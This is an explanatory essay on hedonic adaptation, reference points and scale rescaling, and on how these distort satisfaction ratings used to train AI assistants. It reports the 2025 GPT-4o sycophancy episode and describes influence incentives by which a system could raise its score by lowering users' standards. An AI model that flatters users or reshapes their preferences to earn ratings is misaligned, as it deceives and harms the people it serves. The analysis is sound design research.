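# Shifting Baselines and Hedonic Adaptation in AI Systems That Optimize Human Wellbeing

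## Why satisfaction is a moving target for an AI system

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of a lasting change in circumstances to affect a person's feelings less over time. A raise, a quieter street or a chronic illness usually matters a great deal in the first weeks and less a year later. Psychologists have developed theories of hedonic adaptation since the 1940s, and economists and philosophers disagree about what it means for public policy. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems partly on what people say they like, so the training optimizes a score that depends on people's changing standards.

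Suppose a company runs an AI assistant for household paperwork, such as tax forms, insurance claims, and letters to a landlord. Users rate each session from 1 to 10, and the company rewards the assistant for high ratings. In the first January, the assistant gets about a third of the forms wrong and the average rating is 7. A spring upgrade eliminates almost all the errors, and the average rises to 8.5. By the next January, the average is back at 7, even though the assistant is at least as good as it was in spring.

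The company cannot tell from the ratings alone what happened. Users may enjoy the service no more than they did before the upgrade, or they may still enjoy it more but now give a 7 for the same enjoyment that earned an 8.5 in spring. A rival may have launched something better. Many of the old users may also have left, and the new ones never used the version that botched the forms. These explanations call for different responses, but training on the average rating alone treats them all alike.

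### How people's standards move

The simplest explanation for the slide back to 7 is that users got used to the better service. *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) traces this kind of fading to several causes. A foul smell becomes less unpleasant because the nose registers it less. A person who has lost the use of their legs builds the arm strength to use a wheelchair, and may take up Scrabble in place of tennis. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues, 2022) adds coping strategies and support from other people, and argues that the term covers a range of different processes.

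The theory began in the study of colour vision, and Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, follows it from there into psychology and economics. The psychologist Harry Helson proposed that each person has an adaptation level, the level of a stimulus that draws a neutral response, and that past stimuli determine where it lies. Someone who has mostly lifted light objects will find a given box heavy, while someone used to heavy ones will find the same box light. A later version of the model, which Frederick and Loewenstein set out, gives recent experience more weight:

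AL(t) = a × X(t−1) + (1 − a) × AL(t−1)

Here X is the objective level of something good, AL is the adaptation level, and a is the speed of adaptation, between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the person's feeling at time t is X(t) − AL(t). Frederick and Loewenstein work through a week with a = 0.5 for someone long used to a level of 3. On Tuesday the level rises to 5 and the person feels +2. On Wednesday it rises to 12, which feels like +8 because the adaptation level is only 4. Wednesday's high level raises the adaptation level to 8, so Thursday's level of 4 feels like −4. On Friday the level is 5, which felt like +2 on Tuesday but now feels like −1. Over two more days at 5, the feeling moves back towards zero.

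If users of the paperwork assistant adapted at that speed each month, an upgrade worth 1.5 points when new would be worth 0.75 in its second month and less than 0.1 by the fifth. If people like having their paperwork done at all, the average would still settle at 7, well above the middle of the scale. Frederick and Loewenstein allow for this by adding a constant to the formula when something is pleasant in itself, as pizza is even when it is only average.

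They also distinguish two processes that could produce the same flat rating. When the adaptation level shifts, a person's neutral point moves, but they remain at least as sensitive to differences as before. A new prisoner is miserable in a seven-foot cell and sees little difference between that and a nine-foot one, but once the small cell feels neutral, the extra two feet matter a good deal. Desensitization dulls the whole response, so the person has little motive to seek any change. Users whose neutral point had shifted would be furious at one botched form, while desensitized users would hardly react.

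In *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society* (1971), the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell extended Helson's model from judgements of weight and colour to happiness, and introduced the phrase "hedonic treadmill". They argued that each new pleasure raises the adaptation level against which the next is judged, so only a constant stream of new good things could keep anyone satisfied. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, quote Brickman and Campbell's corollary that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood". Another corollary was that no policy could make a population happier for long.

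Researchers have since abandoned that strong version. They now speak of a set point, the level of happiness to which a person is said to return after a change. In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006), Diener, Lucas and Scollon concluded that set points are not neutral and differ from person to person. Luhmann and Intelisano find that most people's happiness is stable, but that studies following people through events such as widowhood and unemployment also found lasting changes.

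Users may also judge the assistant against something other than their own past with it. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, made such comparisons part of the theory of choice. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, the level against which they judge what they now have, and much less as final amounts. Brickman and Campbell had already stressed other people as a source of this reference point, since a salary higher than last year's can still disappoint someone whose co-workers earn more. Expectations are another source. Frederick and Loewenstein cite work by Bernard van Praag and colleagues in which the income people called sufficient depended partly on what they expected in future. *Economic growth and the human lot* describes how rising aspirations might cancel the effect of rising incomes. This was the economist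 Richard Easterlin's explanation for the Easterlin paradox, in which average happiness stays flat while the economy grows.

Reference points adjust unevenly to recent experience. Frederick and Loewenstein mention Russian émigrés who lost their wealth in 1917 and, judging by their memoirs, felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing themselves to what they once had. In the questionnaire studies in *Reference Point Adaptation*, which used questions about stock prices, people's reference points moved further after a gain than after a loss of the same size. If that holds for services too, users will get used to an improvement faster than to a decline.

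Standards can also shift between people, even when no one's feelings fade. Shifting baseline syndrome is the tendency of each generation to take the conditions of its own early life as normal, so that long-term changes go unnoticed. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described it in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), where each generation of experts measured losses against the already depleted fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers. User turnover has a similar but faster effect on a product's ratings. People who join the paperwork assistant after the upgrade don't remember a botched tax return, so they take the upgraded version as normal.

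### How satisfaction becomes a training signal

Developers collect human judgments and train a model to predict them, rather than writing a formula for satisfaction. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first and last steps of the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare candidate responses and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Between these steps there is often a reward model, which is trained on human judgments and used to score the AI system's behaviour during training. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. Developers commonly fit these scores so that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B rises with r(A) − r(B). They then adjust the assistant, over many trial responses, to raise its score, which is a prediction of approval.

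Rising standards affect star ratings and thumbs-ups more than side-by-side comparisons. A rater whose standards have risen thinks less of both responses in a pair but still prefers the better one, so much of the shift cancels out. A star rating or thumbs-up depends on how the response compares with what the user has come to expect, so it falls as expectations rise.

How often a developer retrains the reward model also matters, because the model reflects the standards raters had when they gave their ratings. Leaving it unchanged for years risks lock-in, which means holding people to the standards or preferences they had when the objective was set. If the developer instead retrains it every month on fresh ratings, the target follows people's standards as they change, including changes the assistant caused. That can create an influence incentive, a feature of an objective that makes changing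 the person's standards or preferences part of the best strategy. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as users with lower expectations give higher scores and the assistant's behaviour affects what they expect.

User ratings do enter training directly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company had also tested the model on a small share of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI judged that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025). An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much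 on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. The problem OpenAI reported was flattery, not a shift in users' standards. But a signal that doesn't capture how a user's relationship to the product changes over time will also miss adaptation.

### What the score is supposed to measure

Engagement is what people do, such as how long they stay, how often they come back, and whether they renew. A momentary rating is what they say about one response or session. Life satisfaction is a person's judgment of their life as a whole, which researchers usually collect by questionnaire. Ratings and questionnaire answers are both reported satisfaction, the number or rating a person gives when asked how satisfied they are. Latent wellbeing is how well off the person actually is or feels. It does not appear in any log file, and all the other measures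 are proxies for it.

What people enjoy in the moment can differ from what they endorse on reflection. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who enjoys smoking but despises the habit and worries about their health. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again, and engagement figures may reflect wanting long after liking has faded. In another example from Anderson and colleagues, a user keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting answer wins every comparison, but repeated over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies don't capture that delay. An athlete's hard training session is the opposite case, uncomfortable at the time but a source of pride later. Developers still rely on momentary signals because they are plentiful and easy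 to collect, while asking about regret or progress means going back to the user days or weeks later.

Even an honest answer to the right question depends on how the user interprets the rating scale. Rescaling is a change in what the steps of the scale mean to the user, with no change in latent wellbeing. Klausen and colleagues note that critics raised this possibility against Helson as early as 1961 and that he vehemently rejected it, insisting that adaptation changes the experience as well as its label.

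Philosophers disagree about what latent wellbeing consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines wellbeing as what is ultimately good for a person and sorts the standard theories into three families. This follows a division Derek Parfit made in 1984, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes and challenges. Hedonist theories identify wellbeing with the balance of pleasure over pain. On that view, if users of the paperwork assistant truly feel no better than before the upgrade, they have lost most of its benefit. Desire theories identify wellbeing with getting what one wants, so a user who still wants correct tax returns and now gets them is better off, whatever their mood. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If the list includes free time or security, the saved evenings and avoided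 fines count even for someone who no longer notices them.

Adaptive preferences are a problem for desire theories of wellbeing. People form these preferences by adjusting to limited options, such as when they stop wanting what they cannot have. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised this concern about people living in deprivation, and it applies to any system that could raise its score by getting people to want less.

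### Reference points and baselines

In the evaluation of an AI system, a baseline is the standard that a designer or evaluator chooses for scoring the system's effect on people. It is set in a specification or an evaluation plan, whereas a reference point is in the user's mind and moves whether or not anyone decides that it should. For the paperwork assistant, the baseline could be the service before the upgrade or the lives of similar people who have no assistant. In the second January, the assistant offers nothing special relative to users' reference points, but it spares a third of those same users a botched form relative to the old error rate.

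Baselines and reference points are easy to confuse because psychologists write of a "return to baseline" when they mean a return to the set point. A set point is a level of happiness, whereas a reference point is usually a level of circumstances, such as an income, a cell size or an error rate. In Pauly's shifting baseline syndrome, scientists' personal reference points became the official baseline for judging the health of a fishery. Similarly, when a company rewards raw satisfaction ratings, its users' reference points become the baseline without anyone deciding that they should.

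### The questions a designer has to answer

Anyone who starts by writing the objective will have answered most of the following questions by accident.

1. How far do people adapt to this kind of change, and how fast? The answer determines when to measure.
2. When ratings drift back, have people's feelings changed or only their use of the scale?
3. Could the system raise its score more cheaply by changing people's standards than by serving them better?
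4. If people become content with less, does their contentment count as wellbeing?
5. Which baseline should the system's score start from, and who has the authority to choose it?
6. What happens to that baseline once the people who remember earlier conditions are gone?
7. What objective would still reward real improvement after standards have moved, without holding people to preferences they have outgrown?
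8. After release, what evidence would show that the system is exploiting adaptation or entrenching it?

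## Measuring how far and how fast people adapt

The best-known evidence for hedonic adaptation is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman of 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners reported slightly more happiness than a control group, but in so small a sample the difference could be due to chance. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the controls. Collins, in *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?*, gives their average as 2.96, against 3.82 for the controls, on a scale from 0 to 5. Despite this gap, the study is popularly retold as showing that both groups were soon about as happy as everyone else.

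Collins thinks the study became famous because most people would have expected a far bigger gap. That is a fair reason to find the result surprising, but there was still a gap. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, describe the accident victims as "significantly and substantially less happy" than the comparison group.

The misreading has reached people who design AI systems. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) cite the 1978 study as showing that major life events had a "negligible effect" on happiness. Their model of hedonic adaptation for recommender systems returns a user's ratings to a fixed level whatever the system recommends. They warn that the model needs testing on real data. A designer who used the model without that test would be assuming that no improvement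 lasts.

Even read correctly, the 1978 study can't measure adaptation, because it relied on participants' memories of how happy they had been before the win or the accident. Lucas and colleagues point out that the accident victims may have been young, active people with above-average happiness. If so, their happiness dropped more than the gap with the controls suggests. In 1982 Roxane Silver improved on the design by following people with spinal-cord injuries from the first week after the accident to the eighth, when their positive emotions outweighed their negative ones. But Silver had no measurement from before the accident either, and eight weeks is a short time for judging how people adapt to a permanent injury.

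### Following the same people through an event

A panel event study supplies the missing measurement from before the event. It uses a panel survey, which interviews the same people year after year. Some of them will marry or lose a job between interviews, and researchers can then compare each person's answers before and after.

Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, applied this method to six events in the German Socio-Economic Panel. They used twenty yearly rounds, from 1984 to 2003, with more than 130,000 answers to the question of how satisfied people were with their lives, from 0 to 10. For unemployment, they estimated this equation:

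LS(i,t) = α(i) + β·X(i,t) + θ0·U0(i,t) + θ1·U1(i,t) + … + θ5·U5(i,t) + ε(i,t)

LS(i,t) is the life satisfaction that person i reports in year t. α(i) is that person's usual level, so the equation compares each person only with themselves in other years. X covers other influences, such as health, income, age and the calendar year, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. U0 equals 1 if the person became unemployed within the past year and 0 otherwise. U1 is the same indicator for the second year out of work, and so on up to U5, which covers the sixth year and beyond.

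Each θ is then the effect of unemployment, in points, at a given time since the job loss. If all the θs are about equal, people have not adapted. If they shrink over time, people are adapting, and the faster they shrink, the faster people are adapting. If the later ones are indistinguishable from zero, adaptation is complete. Clark and colleagues ran a second regression with markers for the years before each event, to detect effects that people felt before it happened.

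The markers apply only while a person remains out of work. If they also covered people who had since found jobs, the rise in wellbeing from a new job would look like adaptation to unemployment.

The table gives a selection of the estimates of Clark and colleagues, in points on the 0–10 scale, with men first and women second.

| Event | Year before | First year | Third year | After five years or more |
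|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.27 / −0.23 | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15 |
| Marriage | +0.32 / +0.20 | +0.31 / +0.39 | +0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| Divorce | −0.49 / −0.02 | −0.07 / −0.05 | +0.21 / −0.05 | +0.56 / +0.30 |
| Widowhood | −0.14 / −0.53 | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27 / 0.00 | +0.31 / +0.32 |
| Birth of a child | +0.10 / +0.20 | +0.06 / +0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
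| Layoff | −0.16 / −0.14 | −0.25 / −0.14 | +0.01 / +0.08 | +0.06 / 0.00 |

Clark and colleagues conclude that people adapt fully to all of these events except unemployment. The boost from marriage is gone by the third year. Men who stay out of work for four to five years are 0.85 points below their usual level, slightly worse than in their first year. Women's loss seems to ease after about four years, but that estimate is based on very few people, with only 33 observations from those unemployed for five years or more. The layoff figures hold a person's current job and income constant, so they leave out the harm of still being out of work.

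"Full adaptation" here means only that the researchers could not statistically distinguish the later effect from zero, which is weaker than showing that it is zero. Widowers in their third year are 0.27 points down, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.62 to +0.08. That interval is consistent with a complete recovery, but also with more than half of the original loss remaining.

The divorce figures have a different problem. Long-divorced men appear to be half a point happier than their usual level, but in each of the four years before the divorce they were already 0.25 to 0.49 points below that level. The researchers included some of those bad years when they calculated the usual level, which probably exaggerates the recovery. A company could exaggerate an improvement in the same way if it measured baseline satisfaction just before replacing a product that users had come to hate.

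All of these figures also assume that people keep using the 0–10 scale in the same way. If people rescale, meaning that they change what a given score stands for, this could explain fading in survey answers without adaptation. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, find that the effect of having a child turns positive once they correct for rescaling.

### How much people differ

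Richard Lucas, Andrew Clark, Yannis Georgellis and Ed Diener wrote both the 2003 paper on marital status and the 2008 paper on the six events. Both papers use the German panel, but their findings on widowhood differ.

In the 2003 paper, Lucas and colleagues measured a person's earlier level of satisfaction using only data from at least two years before the event. They then estimated one effect for the years around the event and another for all years from the second year after it. Among 513 people who lost a spouse and did not remarry, satisfaction fell by 0.86 points around the death and was still 0.40 points below the earlier level in the later years. On average, they came closest to their earlier level after about eight years, when they were still 0.15 points below it.

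In the 2008 estimates, women return to their usual level by the third year. The choice of comparison years may explain a little of the difference. The 2008 paper included the year before the death, when many wives were presumably already caring for a dying husband, but that was only one year among several. The 2008 paper also used five more rounds of the survey, left out East Germans, and adjusted for health and income. The same four researchers got two different recovery times from largely the same survey, which matters to anyone using a recovery time from this literature.

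The two papers agree about the average effect of marriage. Among 1,761 people who married and stayed married, Lucas and colleagues found that satisfaction rose by an average of 0.23 points around the wedding and afterward did not differ from its earlier level. But individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.98 points, and as many people ended up less happy than they started as ended up happier. Someone who started with average satisfaction and whose change was one standard deviation above the mean would move from the 45th percentile of satisfaction to the 75th. If the change was one standard deviation below the mean, that person would drop to the 23rd.

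Early reactions also predicted later ones, with a correlation of 0.88 between a person's change in satisfaction around the wedding and their long-run change. Lucas and colleagues infer that many people settled at a new level instead of returning to the old one. Some of the long-run change may be unrelated to marriage, since satisfaction also shifts for other reasons and the analysis had no comparison group of people who stayed single. Even so, an average effect of zero is poor evidence that an event had no lasting effect on anyone.

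If half of the paperwork assistant's users ended the year a point better off and the other half a point worse off, the average rating would not change, and neither would the company's view of how well people adapt.

### Unemployment, disability and lottery wealth

Some effects persist even on average. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), the same four researchers followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. People who lost their jobs moved back towards their earlier satisfaction but on average did not fully recover it, even after finding new work. Since the remaining drop outlasted the unemployment, it can't be simply a response to being out of a job. It looks more like a lasting change in the person's usual level of satisfaction.

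Disability falls between unemployment and marriage in how fully people adapt to it. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) compared people's mental wellbeing before and after they became disabled, and estimated that they recovered 30% to 50% of the initial loss, depending on how severe the disability was. At those rates, someone whose wellbeing first dropped by 2 points would remain 1 to 1.4 points below their original level. They call their calculations "illustrative" and ask for more research on other data. They also discuss what the figures might mean for the courts, where the extent of adaptation bears on how much compensation an injured person should get.

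*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) is a much stronger test of lottery wins than the 1978 study. It surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major draw and compared winners of large prizes with matched players. The researchers committed to their method of analysis in advance, so they could not pick whichever comparison gave the neatest result. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain lasted for more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

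A lottery has an advantage over the German panel because chance picks the winners, whereas Lucas and colleagues found that people who would later marry were already more than a quarter of a point above average years before the wedding. With a random draw, similar players who won less can stand in for the missing data on the winners' earlier happiness. The weakness of the Swedish design is that the survey began five years after the draw, so it would have missed an early surge of happiness that soon faded. It does show that a substantial part of the gain lasted.

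How far people adapt depends at least as much on the kind of change as on whether it is good or bad, and people differ widely in how they respond to the same change. The gain from marriage fades and the harm from unemployment lasts, but the gain from lottery wealth also lasts, and the harm from widowhood, the worst shock in the German data, fades a long way. A designer who puts a single decay rate into a model of user satisfaction will therefore be wrong about most users in most parts of their lives.

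### Songs, paintings and stickers

Marriage and widowhood are a long way from using an app. Laboratory studies of small pleasures look more relevant, and Curmei and colleagues collect several, all with ratings on a 100-point scale:

- Listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it.
- Viewers' happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three viewings of 15 seconds each.
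- Pictures from an image search lost between 1.75 and 7.75 points over six viewings of ten seconds, depending on their sentimental value.
- Students who chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later.

These are large effects for such brief exposures, and the materials resemble what people scroll past on a phone. But the rates don't extend to months or years. At the pace of the song experiment, a listener would lose all 100 points in under six minutes, yet people play favourite songs for decades. They tire of a song within a session and recover between sessions, and an experiment that stops after a minute can't detect that recovery. A feed's content also keeps changing, so a user may be sick of one video and still enjoy the service, or enjoy each video while getting less and less out of the service as a whole.

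Repetition can also make people like something more, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people looked at pictures of invented products in various proportions. Each additional exposure raised the rated attractiveness of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain shrank to 0.03 points. So people's liking for digital content may rise or fall at first, and a designer has to measure the change for each product.

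A tool such as the paperwork assistant also differs from a sticker in that much of its value comes from what it does, such as preventing a fine or freeing an evening. Users may go on enjoying the free evening after they have stopped noticing the tool. In that respect the tool may be more like the Swedish prize money, though confirming this would require a long follow-up.

### Fitting a half-life

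Suppose a long follow-up exists, and an improvement that first raised users' life satisfaction by 1.0 point raises it by only 0.4 points two years later. A simple model of the fading is:

E(t) = L + (E0 − L) × 2^(−t/h)

E(t) is the effect after t years, and E0 is the effect at the start, here 1.0. L is the part that never fades, and h is the half-life, the time the fading part takes to halve. The simplest form of Helson's adaptation-level model sets L to zero. When its speed of adaptation is 0.5 per month, h is one month.

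If adaptation is full, L = 0 and the equation becomes 0.4 = 2^(−2/h), which gives a half-life of about 1.5 years. If adaptation is partial and 0.3 points last for good, then of the 0.7 points that can fade, only 0.1 remain after two years, so 2^(−2/h) = 1/7 and the half-life is about 0.7 years.

To compare the total benefits, add up the effect over time. One point-year is one extra point of satisfaction for one year.

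| | Full adaptation (L = 0) | Partial adaptation (L = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of the fading part | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| Effect after 1 year | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Effect after 2 years | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Effect after 5 years | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Total over 2 years | 1.3 point-years | 1.2 point-years |
| Total over 10 years | 2.2 point-years | 3.7 point-years |
| Total over 40 years | 2.2 point-years | 12.7 point-years |

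Both curves pass through the same two measurements, yet over forty years the improvement with the shorter half-life gives nearly six times the benefit of the other, so a half-life on its own is a bad guide to value. The lasting part of 0.3 points was only a guess, and any value from 0 to 0.4 fits the two measurements perfectly. If adaptation had already finished at 0.4 points, the forty-year total would be about 16 point-years.

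An extra survey after one year would hardly help, because the two curves are then only 0.07 points apart. Clark and colleagues' estimates for marriage, based on about a thousand marriages for each sex, have standard errors of around 0.05 points in the first year, so a study of that size could not reliably detect a gap of 0.07. After five years the gap is 0.2 points, which such a study would have a good chance of detecting, but few products keep the same form or the same users for that long. A company with only two years of data should therefore report a range of estimates for the lasting effect and state which one it uses in its calculations.

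### Running the same study on a product

When a company upgrades every user at once, it is hard to distinguish adaptation from the effects of other events. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem because Germans marry in different years, so they could separate the effect of time since the wedding from whatever was happening in the country in a given year. The paperwork assistant's upgrade reached every user in the same spring, so six months after the upgrade is the same month for everyone. If a rival launches a better product that month, the fall in ratings will look like adaptation.

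The company could avoid this by giving the upgrade to randomly chosen groups at different times and leaving one group on the old version for as long as it reasonably can. It could then estimate a separate θ for each month since the upgrade, as the German researchers did for each year since a job loss, and repeat this for different features and kinds of user. The drawback is that the group that waits keeps getting botched forms.

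People who leave are harder to deal with. About 6% of those who joined the German panel in 1984 dropped out in an average year, even though the organisers offered gifts and tried to send the same interviewer each time. Clark and colleagues say they do not address this problem. An app can lose that share of its users in a month, and the people most disappointed by an upgrade will probably be among the first to leave. If the company surveys only those who stay, it will overestimate how much of the improvement lasts. It needs to pay some of the people who leave to keep answering.

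## Telling adaptation from a changed use of the rating scale

The paperwork assistant's average rating could have fallen back to 7 because users stopped enjoying the better service or because they started grading more strictly. Economists have the same disagreement about the Easterlin paradox, which Richard Easterlin described in 1974 using American data. Average reported happiness stays flat as economies grow, even though at any one time richer people report more happiness than poorer people, and richer countries more than poorer ones.

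### Whether the line is flat

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that there was little evidence that happiness had failed to rise with income. Japan's national survey changed its questions several times between 1958 and 2007, and satisfaction rose with income within each period of unchanged wording. Other critics say that flat happiness in the United States is unsurprising because growth in recent decades did little for the typical household. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor reply that the critics look at periods of about ten years, which are too short to distinguish long-run growth from recovery after a recession. That is a weak answer to the Japanese figures, which span half a century, although each period of unchanged wording is shorter.

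Researchers disagree even about which countries' reported happiness has stayed flat despite economic growth. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, includes China, while Prati and Senik name China and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe as exceptions.

Prati and Senik combined different surveys into a series for the United States, starting with the psychologist Hadley Cantril's interviews in 1959. Respondents answer Cantril's question by placing themselves on an imaginary ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The average answer rose from 6.58 in 1959 to 7.28 in 2008, but the increases came when the series switched from one survey to another, and Prati and Senik see no clear trend within each survey. The American rise may therefore be a result of joining different surveys, which may also have hidden a rise in Japan.

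The two sides disagree by a few tenths of a point, but if people have also changed what they mean by a 7, the correction could be many times larger.

### Two models that predict the same scores

Prati and Senik write each explanation as a formula. Let c be a person's circumstances, r their reference point, h the satisfaction they feel, and f the way they turn that feeling into a number, LS.

Hedonic treadmill: LS = f(h(c, r))

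Rescaling: LS = f(h(c), r)

On the hedonic treadmill, how a person feels depends on their reference point, so someone whose standards rise as fast as their income feels no better. Under rescaling, the person does feel better but expects more of a life before giving it an 8, so the reference point affects only the rating they report.

Suppose someone rates their wellbeing at 7, and then their circumstances improve by enough to add 2 points while their standards also rise by 2 points. If they have adapted (the treadmill model), the two changes cancel out, so they still feel and report a 7. If they have rescaled, they feel a 9 but now use 7 for what they used to call a 9. A larger survey would not distinguish the two models, because both predict that everyone in this position will report a 7.

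Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, calls rescaling "scale norming" and compares it to school marking. Two teachers can agree on how good an essay is and still give it different grades. Similarly, one person can start grading their own life more strictly. They may think about their business when surveyed at the end of the financial year and about their family when surveyed at Christmas. One year they may compare themselves with everyone alive, and the next year only with people like themselves. Someone already at 8 may avoid giving a 9 or 10 to leave room for improvement.

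Fabian's main example is a lottery through which New Zealand gives visas to people from Tonga. The winners who moved had much higher real incomes, yet on a ladder from poorest to richest they placed themselves no higher than the applicants who had lost. Asked where they had stood when they last lived in Tonga, they placed themselves an average of 0.75 steps below their current position. They thought they had moved up, but their current ratings alone would not have shown this.

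Both models can also be true of the same person. Fabian describes someone in a pandemic lockdown who makes a point of being grateful for their health. They start judging their life by a lower standard, and this change in how they rate it makes them feel better.

### Reconstructing past satisfaction from memory

Prati and Senik's method needs one extra question: how satisfied were you some years ago? People answer it using the scale as they use it now, while the answer they gave back then reflects how they used it at the time. If they remember correctly how satisfied they felt, any gap between the two answers comes from a change in how they use the scale.

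The scale can change in two ways. It shifts if the worst and best possible lives both move up by the same amount, k. It stretches if the distance between them grows by a factor d. The reported score is then:

LS = (h − k) / d

Someone who feels 8 on the original scale reports 6 after the scale shifts by 2 points, or 7.3 after it stretches by 10 percent.

People also tend to underrate their past satisfaction for reasons unrelated to the scale. To measure this, Prati and Senik surveyed about 1,600 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that hardly anyone's scale would change in that time. On average, people remembered their earlier satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported it. Prati and Senik add 0.12 points to every remembered score to correct for this.

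k and d are both still unknown, and there is only one gap to estimate them from. Prati and Senik therefore calculate two versions, one in which only the top of the scale moves (k = 0) and one in which the whole scale moves without stretching (d = 1).

The first step for the United States runs from 1959 to 1964. Americans reported satisfaction of 6.58 in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964. In 1964 they also remembered their position five years earlier as 5.92, or 6.04 after the memory correction. If only the top of the scale moved, a life rated 6.58 on the old scale would be rated 6.04 on the new one, so the scale stretched by a factor of 6.58 / 6.04, or about 9 percent. Satisfaction in 1964, measured on the 1959 scale, was then 6.81 × 1.09, or about 7.42. If the whole scale moved, it shifted by 6.58 − 6.04 = 0.54 points, and satisfaction in 1964 was 6.81 + 0.54 = 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

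The general formula in Prati and Senik's main text adds the memory term, but their model implies subtracting it, as the tables of results do. Their appendix subtracts the term when it first sets out the model but adds it when deriving the general formula. In the second calculation, adding the term would accumulate error at each step and give a final figure for 2004–08 of about 14.9 instead of 12.7.

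They repeat the step for each five-year period up to 2008. The table compares what people reported with the reconstructed figures for the United States and three later cases. Each reconstruction uses the scale of a single year: 1959 for the United States, 2022 for Germany, 2016 for France and 2018 for Ukraine.

| Country and period | Reported | Reconstructed, only the top moves | Reconstructed, whole scale moves |
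|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1959–63 to 2004–08 | 6.59 → 7.11 | 6.59 → 17.21 | 6.59 → 12.68 |
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 → 7.69 | 7.30 → 6.71 | 7.30 → 6.71 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 → 6.72 | 6.72 → 6.61 | 6.72 → 6.61 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 → 4.67 | 4.66 → 3.26 | 4.66 → 2.66 |

A score of 17 on a ten-step ladder means that the average American in 2008 was well above what Americans in 1959 imagined as the best possible life. On either assumption, satisfaction at least roughly doubled while income per person almost tripled, so the paradox disappears.

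The other three rows show that the correction can also be downward. Germans and French people reported slightly more satisfaction in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in 2019. Yet when Germans looked back from 2022, they rated 2020 at 6.58 and each of the three years before it at about 7.2. Prati and Senik infer that people lowered their idea of the best possible life during the lockdowns, which kept their scores up even though they felt worse.

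Ukrainians gave almost the same average rating in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But in 2023 they rated 2018 from memory at an average of 6.56, nearly two points above what Ukrainians had reported in 2018. The reconstructed loss is between 1.4 and 2 points. Some of the gap between the remembered and reported ratings may be because the two surveys interviewed different people and millions of Ukrainians had left the country in between.

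### Whether to trust the memories

People remember their past satisfaction poorly. Fabian notes that in the early years of the German Socio-Economic Panel, people's recollection of their satisfaction a year earlier had a correlation of only 0.5 with what they had reported at the time. Random errors largely cancel out in a national average, but a consistent tendency to underrate past satisfaction would add up over nine steps.

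Memory error would have to be large to explain the whole American result. If the whole scale moves, an error of 0.6 points, five times the estimate, still leaves satisfaction rising from 6.6 to about 8.4. Canceling the rise would take an error of about 0.8 points at every step. Two-week surveys by the psychologist Farid Anvari found an error of 0.13 points in Western countries but about 0.45 in South Africa, so the same correction doesn't apply to every population.

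Prati and Senik assume that an error measured over two weeks also applies to five years, which is harder to establish. As a check, they asked 557 British people to recall their income from one and two years earlier, and the average error was the same for both. But income is a fact people can look up or work out, and a belief that life generally gets better can have little effect on how they remember their lives two weeks earlier.

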